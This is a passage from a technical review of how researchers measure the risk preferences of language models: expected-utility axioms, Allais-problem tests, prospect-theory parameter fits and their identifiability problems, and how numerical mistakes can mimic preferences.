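| Reflexivity | "A" and "B" are equally likely when both label the same portfolio | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.000 throughout |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios form no cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
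| Continuity | The model's preference crosses indifference as a portfolio improves step by step | 1.000 throughout |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The odds between two portfolios stay the same when a clearly worse third joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, and the other 11 models all scored above 0.95. These scores are compatible with the failures Tak and colleagues found, because Buchanan and Foster correct for position before they check for cycles, while Tak and colleagues count an answer that depends on position as a failure. The near-zero reflexivity scores show that position has a strong effect when nothing else separates the options. Together, the two studies suggest that non-thinking models rank clearly different portfolios consistently but choose by position when the choice is close.

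Several models also scored low on independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is easy to confuse with the independence axiom. It concerns which options are on the menu. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should still prefer tea when stale coffee is added. The independence axiom concerns the contents of the lotteries, and the Allais problem tests it with only two options in each choice.

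An agent can satisfy either condition and violate the other. Suppose an agent distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes, values each lottery separately and then chooses by the logistic rule. Adding a third option does not change its odds of choosing one of the original two over the other, yet it can still give the Allais answers. Conversely, if an agent's average utilities obey the independence axiom but its noise is Thurstonian, adding an option will generally change those odds. The low scores are therefore not evidence against expected utility itself.

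They do show that the strength of a model's preference depends on the menu. In a typical comparison, the odds changed about fifteenfold for Gemma 4, which scored 0.122, and by about 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.920. A fifteenfold change matters little if it lowers the probability of choosing a portfolio from 99.9% to 98.5%, but it can also turn a 94% preference into an even split. Buchanan and Foster find that the ranking stays fairly stable even though the strength of preference changes.

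The paper also suggests that sensitivity to position explains these low scores, since models with strong position effects show the largest changes. Its table offers little support for this. Across the 12 models, the reflexivity and irrelevant-alternatives scores correlate at only about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on irrelevant alternatives.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models largely adhere to their measures of the axioms of utility theory. But they do not test the independence axiom, which separates expected utility from prospect theory and most of its other rivals.

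### The probability triangle

Economists use a triangle diagram to show what the independence axiom adds. Each point in the triangle is a lottery over the same three prizes, say $0, $50 and $100. The horizontal axis gives the probability of $0 and the vertical axis the probability of $100. The probability of $50 is whatever remains. At each corner, the lottery pays one of the three prizes for certain.

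An indifference line connects lotteries that an agent finds equally good. Set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and let m be the utility of $50. The expected utility of a lottery is then

m + (1 − m)·p(100) − m·p(0).

To stay on the same indifference line, the agent needs the chance of $100 to rise by m/(1 − m) for each unit increase in the chance of $0. This slope is the same everywhere in the triangle, so expected utility implies straight, parallel lines. A risk-neutral agent has m = 0.5 and a slope of 1. With utility √x, m is about 0.71 and the slope about 2.4, because a risk-averse agent needs a larger increase in the chance of $100 to accept the same increase in the chance of $0.

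The Allais problem can be drawn in a triangle whose corners are the prizes $0, $3,000 and $4,000. Moving from the sure $3,000 to the 80% chance of $4,000 adds 0.2 to the chance of $0 and 0.8 to the chance of $4,000, which is a slope of 4. In the pair with smaller probabilities, the increases are 0.05 and 0.2, so the slope is again 4. An agent with parallel indifference lines must therefore choose the safer option in both pairs or the riskier option in both. The usual human answers require lines steeper than 4 near the sure $3,000 and flatter than 4 near the $0 corner. Economists call this pattern fanning out, and cumulative prospect theory can produce it.

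Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small chat model from Google, across this triangle. They showed the model two gambles with possible payoffs of $0, $50 and $100, kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random new gamble, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. Each prompt contained only the current pair, in random order. Gambles that the model tends to choose survive longer, so the surviving gambles cluster in the parts of the triangle it prefers.

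An expected-utility maximizer would produce straight, parallel contours on such a map even if it made errors, as long as the errors depended only on the expected utilities. Zhu and colleagues report that the map for Gemma resembled neither this pattern nor the one they computed from cumulative prospect theory. They conclude that describing language models' choices may require separate theories of choice.

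That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Zhu and colleagues compared the pictures by eye, used a single set of parameters for prospect theory, and did not test statistically how far the map departs from either theory. They also smoothed the 3,000 choices to draw the contours, and both sampling error and smoothing can make a straight contour look curved. The result gives reason to doubt that models of human choice transfer to Gemma. A direct test of independence on the same model would show whether that doubt is justified.

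### Arithmetic and memory

Researchers have tested older OpenAI models on the Allais problem itself. *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* found that text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, violated independence in the opposite direction from people. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024) gave GPT-4 both versions of the problem with the textbook payoffs, and it passed both.

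GPT-4 passed by choosing the option with the higher expected value. It calculated $3,200 and $3,000 for the original pair, and $800 and $750 for the pair with smaller probabilities, and took the riskier option both times. It did the same in the common-consequence version, where the riskier option's expected value is only $9 higher in each pair. For the original pair, it wrote that a risk-averse person might prefer the certain $3,000, but then adopted a risk-tolerant attitude without giving a reason.

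A model that always chose by expected value would satisfy all the axioms, but four answers to questions that look like textbook exercises are weak evidence that GPT-4 always chooses this way. They may show only that it can solve such exercises. GPT-4 violated expected utility in the Ellsberg problem, where some probabilities are unknown and expected value cannot be calculated.

A model may also have been trained on the problem itself. Textbooks and papers have repeated Kahneman and Tversky's payoffs for decades, usually with the majority's answers and an explanation of why they violate expected-utility theory. A model trained on this material could reproduce either the majority's answers or the ones consistent with the theory.

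Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models six classic questions about preferences. The larger and newer models answered more like people and less like expected-utility maximizers. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues compared models of different sizes and ages, whereas Tak and colleagues looked at the effect of thinking, which may be why their results look opposite.

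Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the newer models more human-like. Better recall of famous experiments would produce the same trend, and six questions cannot separate the two explanations. When prompted to think as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the models gave modestly more rational answers, so their answers depend partly on the role the prompt suggests.

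New payoffs make a model less likely to recall a problem it has seen, but rescaling the old ones may not be enough. Ge and colleagues offered a choice between a 33% chance of $100 and a 34% chance of $96, which are the textbook payoffs of $2,500 and $2,400 divided by 25. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) goes further and changes the structure of the decision in another famous gamble, the St. Petersburg game.

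An experimenter could find out whether a model is calculating expected value by varying the smaller prize. Unfamiliar numbers alone would not reveal this, because a model that calculates can handle any numbers. The experimenter would first offer a 74% chance of $5,150 or a smaller sure sum, and adjust the sure sum until the model picks each option half the time. Both probabilities would then be cut to a quarter of their original values, and the experimenter would look for the switching point again as the model chooses between an 18.5% chance of $5,150 and a 25% chance of the smaller prize.

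An expected-utility maximizer switches at the same sum in both cases. That sum is $3,811 for a model that calculates expected value and lower for one that is consistently risk-averse. A model with the human pattern will switch at a lower sum when the smaller prize is certain than when it is not, and the difference measures the violation in dollars.

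## Fitting prospect theory to model gambles

An Allais test can show that a model violates expected utility, but not how it chooses instead. To describe how it chooses, researchers take a theory with a few adjustable parameters and find the values that best reproduce the model's answers. Most use prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 as a description of human choice. The results for language models conflict. In some fits, losses count several times as much as equal gains, while in others they count for almost nothing. Much of this conflict comes from the fitting rather than the models.

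### Value, weight and choice

In prospect theory, an agent values changes from a reference point, here $0, rather than its total wealth. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for a loss.

Like the curvature of a utility function, α determines the agent's attitude to risk. An agent with α below 1 is risk-averse over gains and risk-seeking over losses. Losing a second $50 subtracts less value than losing the first, so the agent prefers a 50% chance of losing $100 to a certain loss of $50. The parameter λ measures loss aversion. At λ = 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain.

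A weighting function replaces each stated probability p with

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ = 1, each probability counts at its stated value. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.685 as the human benchmark, at which a 10% chance counts as 17% and a 90% chance as 77%. Values of γ above 1 shrink small probabilities.

A gamble that pays a gain x with probability p and a loss y with probability q then has the value

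V = w(p)·v(x) + w(q)·v(y).

If both outcomes are gains, the agent treats the smaller one as certain and weights only the extra value of the larger one. The logistic rule from earlier then turns the difference in value between two options into a choice rate, with V in place of utility and usually without the lean b. A low τ again means noisy choices.

Suppose an agent can accept or decline a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $60. With linear values and undistorted probabilities (α = γ = 1), the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × λ × 60 = 50 − 30λ. At λ = 1 this is +20, so the agent should accept. At λ = 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate for people, it is −17.5, so the agent should decline. The choice switches at λ ≈ 1.67. If τ is 0.1, the predicted acceptance rate falls from 88% at λ = 1 to 15% at λ = 2.25.

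The agent with λ = 2.25 violates none of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms in this example. It maximizes expected utility with a utility function that is steeper below zero than above it. Loss aversion conflicts with expected utility theory only if a change of wording moves the reference point, so that the same outcome is a gain in one question and a loss in another. An agent that weights probabilities (γ ≠ 1), however, violates the independence axiom. So γ matters more than λ for determining whether models maximize expected utility, although most of the discussion is about λ.

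### Parameters that can stand in for each other

Suppose a model must choose between losing $40 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $100. With α = γ = 1, the options are worth −40λ and −50λ, so the choice rate depends only on the product of τ and λ. An agent with λ = 2.25 and τ = 0.1 and an agent with λ = 1 and τ = 0.225 both avoid the gamble in 90% of trials. Loss-only gambles therefore cannot separate λ from τ, however many trials are run. Adding gain-only gambles helps only if the model is equally noisy about gains and losses. The direct evidence on loss aversion comes from mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss.

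The three pairs of lotteries that Ge and colleagues used contain no mixed gambles. When they fitted the standard version, with λ and a single τ, both parameters reached the upper limit of 1,000 for several reasoning models. They therefore preferred a version without λ, with one τ for gains and another for losses. This greatly changed the estimates for their 360 human participants. The standard version gave α = 0.04 and γ = 0.13, which imply extreme risk aversion and extreme distortion of probabilities. The other version gave α = 0.87 and γ = 0.79, similar to the values for most of the language models. The two versions fit about equally well.

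Curvature and probability weighting can also explain the same valuation. The certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning x is x·w(p)^(1/α), where α sets the curvature of the value function and w is the probability weighting function. If a model values a 50% chance of $100 at $30, α could be 0.58 with no distortion of probabilities, or the model could value money linearly and weight the 50% chance as 30%. An experiment needs gambles at several probabilities to tell these explanations apart.

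A third problem arises when a model hardly ever varies its answer. In Ge and colleagues' fits, GPT-5.1 is risk-averse (α = 0.87, γ = 0.81) and Olmo-3-32B-Think is risk-seeking (α = 1.33, γ = 1.16). Yet both sets of parameters favour the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs. A wide range of parameter values is consistent with choices this regular, and the fitting program reports only one point in that range. Ge and colleagues advise against reading their parameters as precise estimates.

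### Checking whether the theory fits

A fitting program returns parameters for any set of choices, even random ones, so Wang and colleagues checked the fit before interpreting the parameters. They used 35 pairs of gambles that economists had designed to estimate α, λ and γ in people. In one group of pairs, the safer option pays $40 with a 30% chance and $10 otherwise. The riskier option pays a prize with a 10% chance and $5 otherwise, and the prize rises from $68 in the first pair to $1,700 in the last. Seven of the 35 pairs involve losses. Seven models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5 mini, each answered every pair 256 times.

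Wang and colleagues call a fit reliable if the predicted choice rates differ from the actual ones by no more than 20 percentage points on average and McFadden's pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. Pseudo-R² is zero if the theory predicts no better than a coin flip and one if it predicts every answer with certainty. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both criteria, and the other five models passed.

The pseudo-R² also depends on how noisy the model's choices are. For Qwen2.5-7B it was only 0.116, although the theory predicted its choice rates to within 5 points on average. An agent that follows prospect theory exactly but picks its favoured option in only 70% of trials would score about 0.12. A low value can therefore mean noisy choices rather than a wrong theory. The two failures still count as failures because their predicted rates were off by 26 and 33 points.

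Passing is also weak evidence that the fitted parameters describe a model's attitudes. The same Qwen2.5-7B passed with γ = 3.645, at which a 10% chance counts as about 0.03%, and with λ = 0.01, the lowest value the program allowed. These values reproduce its choices, but they are hard to believe as a description of its attitude to losses.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, instead compared prospect theory with simpler theories. They gave nine models choices between a 50/50 gamble and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12, and ran each model as 30 simulated participants with 90 choices each. A third of the gambles were mixed. They scored each theory with the BIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Prospect theory had the best BIC for eight of the nine models. None of the theories described the choices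 of the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, well.

This result shows which utility function fits better, but it can't reveal a violation of the expected-utility axioms. Every gamble was a coin toss, so Marks and Vollberg left out prospect theory's weighting function. What remains is an expected-utility model whose utility function treats gains and losses differently. The model they label "expected utility" uses one particular utility function, with the same shape on both sides of zero.

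Part of prospect theory's advantage also comes from ties, where the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value. Most of the models gambled in only 11% to 38% of these trials. In a second experiment, the models decided whether to buy a stock. In three of its six runs, with GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the models chose by expected value in every trial except the 184 out of 1,350 in which the possible gain equalled the possible loss, and they declined to buy in all 184. Prospect theory reproduced these choices perfectly with λ = 1.106, but any λ slightly above 1 would do the same, and Marks and Vollberg rightly refuse to interpret the number.

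A model that defaults to the sure option when the two options are otherwise tied would behave the same way. The logistic rule that Tak and colleagues used has a constant that can capture this default, but none of Marks and Vollberg's candidates has one. Adding it would show how much of the remaining loss aversion comes from the default alone.

### How much more a loss counts

Across the nine models, Marks and Vollberg's estimates of λ for mixed gambles range from 0.88 to 1.59, far below the human estimate of 2.25 and below the 1.96 they cite from a recent meta-analysis. The highest estimate is for Llama 4 Maverick, the model that prospect theory fits worst, and the next highest is 1.19.

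λ alone is still a poor summary of these fits, because Marks and Vollberg estimated separate curvatures for gains and losses. A more concrete measure is the gain that would just offset a 50% chance of losing £5. The last column of the table gives this figure, calculated from the fitted parameters and rounded to the nearest 10p.

| Model | α for gains | α for losses | λ | Gain that offsets a £5 loss |
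| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.441 | 0.306 | 1.585 | £8.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.967 | 0.911 | 1.192 | £5.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.917 | 0.892 | 1.080 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.631 | 1.075 | £5.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.387 | 0.383 | 1.046 | £5.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.338 | 0.336 | 1.044 | £5.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.512 | 0.503 | 1.028 | £5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.222 | 0.220 | 1.027 | £5.60 |
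| GPT-4o mini | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.880 | £2.50 |
| People (1992 estimates) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.25 | £12.60 |

Seven of the nine models need a possible win of slightly more than £5 to risk losing £5, so they are close to neutral between gains and losses. GPT-4o mini is not, although its λ of 0.88 looks close to 1. It would risk £5 to win £2.50. This agrees with the raw data, in which it took the gamble in 54% of trials where the gamble had the lower expected value.

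When the two curvatures differ, λ also depends on the unit of money, because it is defined by comparing a loss of one unit with a gain of one unit. If Marks and Vollberg had entered the amounts in pence, the same choices by Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have given λ ≈ 1.54 instead of 1.19.

This problem affects the main result of Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni's *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). They had Qwen2.5-32B choose between gambles and certain payoffs in 56 configurations, 100 times each, and estimated certainty equivalents from its answers. They fitted gains separately from losses and mixed gambles. For gains, the model was close to an expected-value maximizer, with α = 1.062 and γ = 1.001. For losses, they found a curvature of 0.932, γ = 0.800 and λ = 1.542, and they describe the model as needing a gain about 1.5 times the loss to break even.

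That description is right only for amounts close to 1, and Corazzini and colleagues tested amounts from 20 to 200. If the curvature for gains also applies to the mixed gambles, a coin toss that might lose 100 breaks even at a gain of about 83. So over most of the tested range, their parameters describe a model that gives losses slightly less weight than gains. When the prompt gave the model a human name and gender, λ fell to 0.80 and the fit for losses was loose, so this part of the estimate also seems fragile.

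Wang and colleagues' estimates of λ vary much more, from the lower limit of 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to the upper limit of 4 for GPT-5 mini. The seven pairs with losses help explain this. In one of them, the safer option is a coin toss to win or lose $4, and the riskier option is a coin toss to win $30 or lose $21. With linear values, an agent takes the riskier option if its λ is below 26/17 ≈ 1.53. The cut-offs for all seven pairs are 0.29, 1.53, 1.71, 2.42, 3.63, 4.83 and 9.67, and they would be similar with α = 0.5.

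These pairs suit people, whose λ is usually near 2, but eight of Marks and Vollberg's nine models have a λ between 0.29 and 1.53, and no pair has its cut-off in that range. Agents with λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.4, for example, prefer the same option in all seven pairs, so only the noise in their choices can distinguish them.

### Why the same model gets different parameters

The studies disagree partly because some tested newer models. Five of the seven models Wang and colleagues tested are open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and most of Marks and Vollberg's are more recent. *LLM economicus?* (2024), an early study of this kind, reports that GPT-4 Turbo distorted the probabilities of losses more than people do and that GPT-4 was risk-averse over losses, unlike the typical person in prospect theory. But three models appear in two studies each, and the curvatures estimated for the same model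 also differ between studies.

| Model | Study | How the fit treats noise | α for gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Wang and colleagues | τ fixed at 1 | 0.598 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (compressed version) | Corazzini and colleagues | uses certainty equivalents, without τ | 1.062 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wang and colleagues | τ fixed at 1 | 0.495 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ge and colleagues | fits τ for gains and for losses | 0.93 |
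| Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | τ fixed at 1 | 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ge and colleagues | fits τ for gains and for losses | 0.84 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from α values between 0.4 and 0.6 that the models are fairly consistently risk-averse. But their choice rule has no τ, which amounts to fixing it at 1, so the fitted α reflects noise as well as risk aversion. In one of their pairs, the safer option has an expected value of $39 and the riskier one $51.90. With α = 1, the rule predicts that an agent will almost always choose the riskier option. If a risk-neutral model chose the safer option by mistake in one trial out of five, the rule could match its 80% choice rate on this pair only by lowering α to about 0.66. The model would then look as risk-averse as the human benchmark of 0.67.

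Large payoffs make this worse, because the expected values in their pairs differ by as much as $155. With a free τ, the fit could have accounted for the noise without distorting the value function. The fixed τ is probably the main reason their curvatures are lower than those in the other two studies, although the prompts and gambles also differ. Refitting the same 35 pairs with a free τ would show whether it is.

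The prompts also differ in how much reasoning they allow. Wang and colleagues told the open models to answer without reasoning. They let GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason but prohibited them from calculating expected values, to imitate the quick, intuitive answers that economists often ask of people. Marks and Vollberg also asked for only the choice, but did not forbid calculation. Five of their models took the gamble in at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% of trials where it had the lower.

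Neither instruction reveals the model's true attitude to risk. Banning arithmetic shows how a model chooses when it can't use its usual method, but without the ban the experimenter may only be measuring how well the model calculates. Users who ask for financial advice are unlikely to forbid arithmetic, so the version without the ban seems more relevant for predicting behaviour in use.

### Replacing the numbers with words

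Wang and colleagues also tested whether the parameters stay the same when the wording changes. They first had each model choose between a stated chance of $100 and, for example, a "likely" win of $100. They took the model's probability for "likely" to be the stated chance at which it picked each option half the time. This ranged from 5% for Qwen2.5-7B to 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 80% for people. Qwen2.5-7B put "highly unlikely" at 19%, above its 5% for "likely", although Wang and colleagues describe the models' ordering of such phrases as reliable.

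Wang and colleagues then replaced the probabilities in the gambles with pairs of phrases, scaled each pair's probabilities to add up to 100%, and fitted the parameters again for the five open models. Across the four rewritten versions, λ ranged from 0.95 to 2.01 for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.21 in the original, and from 0.01 to 2.26 for Mistral-7B. They conclude that models' preferences change when words replace equivalent numbers.

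The substitutes were not always equivalent to the numbers they replaced. For Llama-3.1-8B, "very unlikely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but their values after scaling were 26% and 74%. Some of the change in λ also has little to do with losses. The first rewritten version changed only the gambles without losses and left the seven mixed pairs in numbers, yet λ for Qwen2.5-7B jumped from the lowest permitted value to the highest.

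Carry-over is possible, since the prompts included some of the model's earlier choices, but a simpler explanation is that the fit barely constrained λ. The fitted α had fallen to 0.01, at which $1 and $1,700 have almost the same value, so the formula predicts choices close to 50/50 whatever λ is. The confidence interval for λ covered the entire permitted range, from 0.01 to 4. The experiment shows that wording changes some models' choices, but it is less informative about which preference changed.

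### What a good fit shows

When prospect theory fits well, a few parameters summarize a model's choice rates on the gambles in the experiment. They help predict its answers to similar gambles, but a good fit doesn't show that the model chooses like a human. Expected-value maximization is the special case α = λ = γ = 1, so a model that calculates expected values correctly will also fit very well. Of the nine models Marks and Vollberg tested, GPT-5 nano had the highest pseudo-R², 0.81, and a plain expected-value rule already reached 0.77. A poor fit is ambiguous too, since a model that makes mistakes with the numbers can produce choices that no theory of preference describes.

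A good fit also doesn't show that the model has an internal value function that it consults whenever money comes up. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how happy or unhappy they would be with each gain or loss, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each prompt contained a single amount, the ratings were strongly curved, with exponents corresponding to α between 0.01 and 0.37, and eight of the nine models gave gains a larger scale than losses. When Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated all the amounts in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The models' choices did not show the bias towards gains, and a choice model built from their ratings did not reliably beat one built from the money amounts.

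The parameters fitted to choices also shift with the format. This matters because a defender of prospect theory could dismiss these ratings as reports about feelings rather than choices. Ge and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the same gambles once with stated probabilities and once as records of past payoffs. With stated probabilities, τ was 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, which means the model's choices followed the fitted values fairly closely for gains and were nearly random for losses. With the records, τ was 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses. Parameters fitted in one format would have predicted the model's choices badly in the other.

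## Mistakes with numbers that look like preferences

An agent that cares only about expected money can look risk-averse if it makes mistakes. Suppose a model tries to maximize expected value but picks the wrong option in 20% of trials, because it misreads a probability, multiplies incorrectly or answers at random. It will choose a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $40 in 80% of trials, and over a sure $60 in 20%.

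If an analyst offers this model only favourable gambles, it will turn down a fifth of them. The analyst will call it risk-averse, having had no chance to see it accept an unfavourable gamble. The same model will be called risk-seeking if it is offered only unfavourable gambles. An analyst who offered sure sums both above and below $50 would see that the model switches between the gamble and the sure sum where a risk-neutral agent does.

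Systematic mistakes are harder to detect. A model that always reads a 50% chance as 35% values the gamble at $35 and takes the $40 every time. A model that reads the probability correctly but has a certainty equivalent of $35 makes the same choice. Repeating the question can't separate them. Fitting prospect theory can't either, since a weight of 35% describes a misreading as well as a deliberate discount.

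### Checks before the main task

In a comprehension check, the model answers a factual question about a lottery, such as how likely the $100 is or what the gamble pays on average. In a dominance check, it makes a choice that anyone who wants more money would make the same way, such as between $50 and $40, or between a 60% and a 50% chance of the same prize. There is nothing to trade off, so wrong answers are mistakes. If a model gets 20% of these wrong, its refusals in the opening example could be mistakes rather than risk aversion.

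A lenient dominance check can miss many errors. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, all 12 models had perfect scores on pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. But the score only measures whether the better portfolio is the more likely answer, so a model that picked the worse one in 45% of trials would still get a perfect score. The result shows that the models understood the numbers, but not that they rarely made mistakes.

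Asking the same question repeatedly gives another estimate of the error rate. If a model has a settled preference but errs independently in 20% of trials, two answers to the same question will disagree in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases, and an analyst can work backwards from the 32% to the 20%. This method is unreliable when the model is nearly indifferent, because a model without a clear preference also contradicts itself. At a temperature near zero, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so repeated questions don't reveal them. Changing the wording and the order of the options between repetitions makes the same mistake less likely to recur.

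### Estimating preferences and errors together

A model that sometimes makes mistakes can still have measurable preferences. Buchanan and Foster value a portfolio at μ − βR, where μ is its expected return in percent and R is the square of its standard deviation plus the square of μ. A positive β means risk aversion. A separate number, κ, measures how strongly differences in this value affect the model's choices. They calculate β by dividing the model's sensitivity to R by its sensitivity to μ and reversing the sign, so noise that weakens both sensitivities in the same proportion does not change β.

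All 12 models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. κ varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4. Suppose one portfolio has a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another has a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation. The estimates imply that both models value the riskier portfolio more highly, but that, without position effects, Llama would pick it only about 53% of the time and Gemma more than 99.9% of the time. Counting choices alone would make Llama look far more cautious, although most of the difference comes from κ.

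*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows for more kinds of error and uses three games rather than lotteries. In one game, a language model and a scripted partner each receive ten tokens per round and decide how many to contribute. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but usually more than one to the pair. In another, contributions can avert a shared loss. In the third, both players draw on a resource that can run out. The prompt states the partner's rule, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

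Their statistical model has a utility function with weights for the player's own money, the partner's money, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome. Five further parameters describe how these values turn into choices:

- precision, or how reliably the player picks actions with higher value;
- the lapse rate, the share of decisions in which it picks any action at random;
- the probability that it looks only one round ahead;
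- a discount on later rounds;
- a tendency to repeat or avoid its previous action.

In a one-off choice between two options, only precision and lapses matter. With τ for precision and ε for the lapse rate, the rule for a gamble becomes

P(gamble) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^−(τ·ΔU)) + ε/2.

The error-prone model from the opening example has a very high τ and an ε of 0.4, because half of its random answers are right by chance.

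To fit the parameters, Abels and colleagues calculate how probable each observed decision would be under a candidate set of preferences and error parameters, and multiply these probabilities together. Candidates get more weight if they make the observed decisions more probable, and a prior also favours those with few errors. The estimate of the preferences averages over all the plausible error parameters, so it reflects uncertainty about, for instance, whether a small contribution means that the player gives the partner's money little weight or that it ignores later rounds.

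The opening example shows how this can change an estimated preference. If an analyst allows for almost no error, only a certainty equivalent just above $40 can explain why the model gambles in 80% of trials against a sure $40. The model then looks nearly indifferent at $40, and therefore risk-averse. If the analyst allows for lapses, any certainty equivalent well above $40 fits equally well, including the true value of $50. The estimate is less precise but no longer wrong, and including the choices against $60 narrows it to between $40 and $60.

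Abels and colleagues tested their approach on three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In most conditions, the prompt told the model what to care about, for example only the environment. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models played 100 of them ten times each, which helps estimate how noisy the choices are. The researchers' predictions for scenarios outside the fit became worse when they assumed near-perfect maximization and fitted only preferences, and also when they fixed the preferences at the instructed values and fitted only errors.

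So neither preferences nor these errors alone explain the choices well. However, both comparisons measure predictive performance, not how much the estimated preferences change when the error terms are left out. Abels and colleagues also caution that fitting preferences and errors together does not separate them uniquely.

Even so, the method can help rule out poor planning as an explanation. In standard one-off questions about sharing money, and without instructions about what to value, all three models weighted the partner's money about as heavily as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. Poor planning would not explain why the models also earned more for themselves in final rounds than their one-off answers predicted, since there was nothing left to plan for.

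### How well models handle probabilities

The argument that apparent preferences are mistakes with numbers also depends on how often models get probabilities wrong. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) checked five models against two rules. The conjunction rule says that two things happening together can't be more likely than either one alone. The monotonicity rule says that an estimate should keep moving in one direction as evidence for that direction accumulates. The table gives the violation rates in English.

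| Model | Conjunction errors | Monotonicity reversals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |

Random estimates would go the wrong way about half the time, so reversal rates near 30% are high. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training after the initial text prediction corrects errors in one-step rules more readily than inconsistent updating over several steps. The models and the people who wrote the test may also disagree about which way some of the evidence points, in which case the models should tend to fail on the same items.

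The models did much better when the odds were stated or easy to work out. On 15 items of this kind, such as a 25% admission rate or a die landing above four, the average error was zero. A model therefore probably doesn't misread "50%" in a lottery prompt, though it could still go wrong when it combines the 50% with the payoffs.

In the main test, which stated no odds, Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the probability that a plan succeeds and, separately, for the probability that it fails, in 60 scenarios such as a student facing an exam. The two answers should add up to 100. The average sum was 4.2 to 16.6 points too high for 14 models, 5.1 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6, and 7.7 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

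Cho and Koshiyama add a model's probabilities for success and failure, and call a sum above 100% optimism and a sum below 100% pessimism. Swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the sum, so it can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. GPT-5.4-mini gave average probabilities of about 57% for success and 56% for failure, which means it overrated whichever outcome the question named.

Inconsistent probability estimates can look like a change in attitude to risk. Suppose a project costs $50 and pays $100 if it succeeds. A model that estimates a 57% chance of success expects $57 and invests. If someone asks for the chance of failure instead and the model answers 56%, that implies a 44% chance of success, so it expects $44 and declines. Its goal is the same in both cases, but it looks willing to take risks in the first and cautious in the second.

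Words leave more room for misreading than numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested how ten models interpret 14 expressions of uncertainty, such as "likely" and "doubtful". The models read sentences in which a named person uses one of these expressions to describe a belief, then estimated how probable that person thinks it is. Seven of the models were closer to the typical answer from a group of 94 people than individual people were on average. GPT-4's mean answers were within about 5 percentage points of the human means, while those of the small model OLMo 7B were off by about 21, not much better than the 25 expected from random answers.

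The models' own beliefs also affected their readings. When the sentences concerned trivia, the six best models answered 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones, although the question was about the speaker's belief. People showed a much smaller difference. If a gamble depends on a drug that analysts think is "likely" to work, a model may therefore decline because it doubts the drug, without being risk-averse.

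These models are now old. Wang and colleagues' estimates for "likely" are more recent, but they come from choices between gambles, so they reflect both how a model interprets the word and anything else that affects those choices.

### Mistakes that act like preferences in use

Someone who lets a model manage money may not care why it declines a bet. A model that usually misreads 50% as 35% will turn down many good even-odds gambles, and its user will miss out on much the same profits as with a risk-averse model. If the mistake is stable, the user can measure it, predict the model's choices from it and correct for it, much as with a preference.

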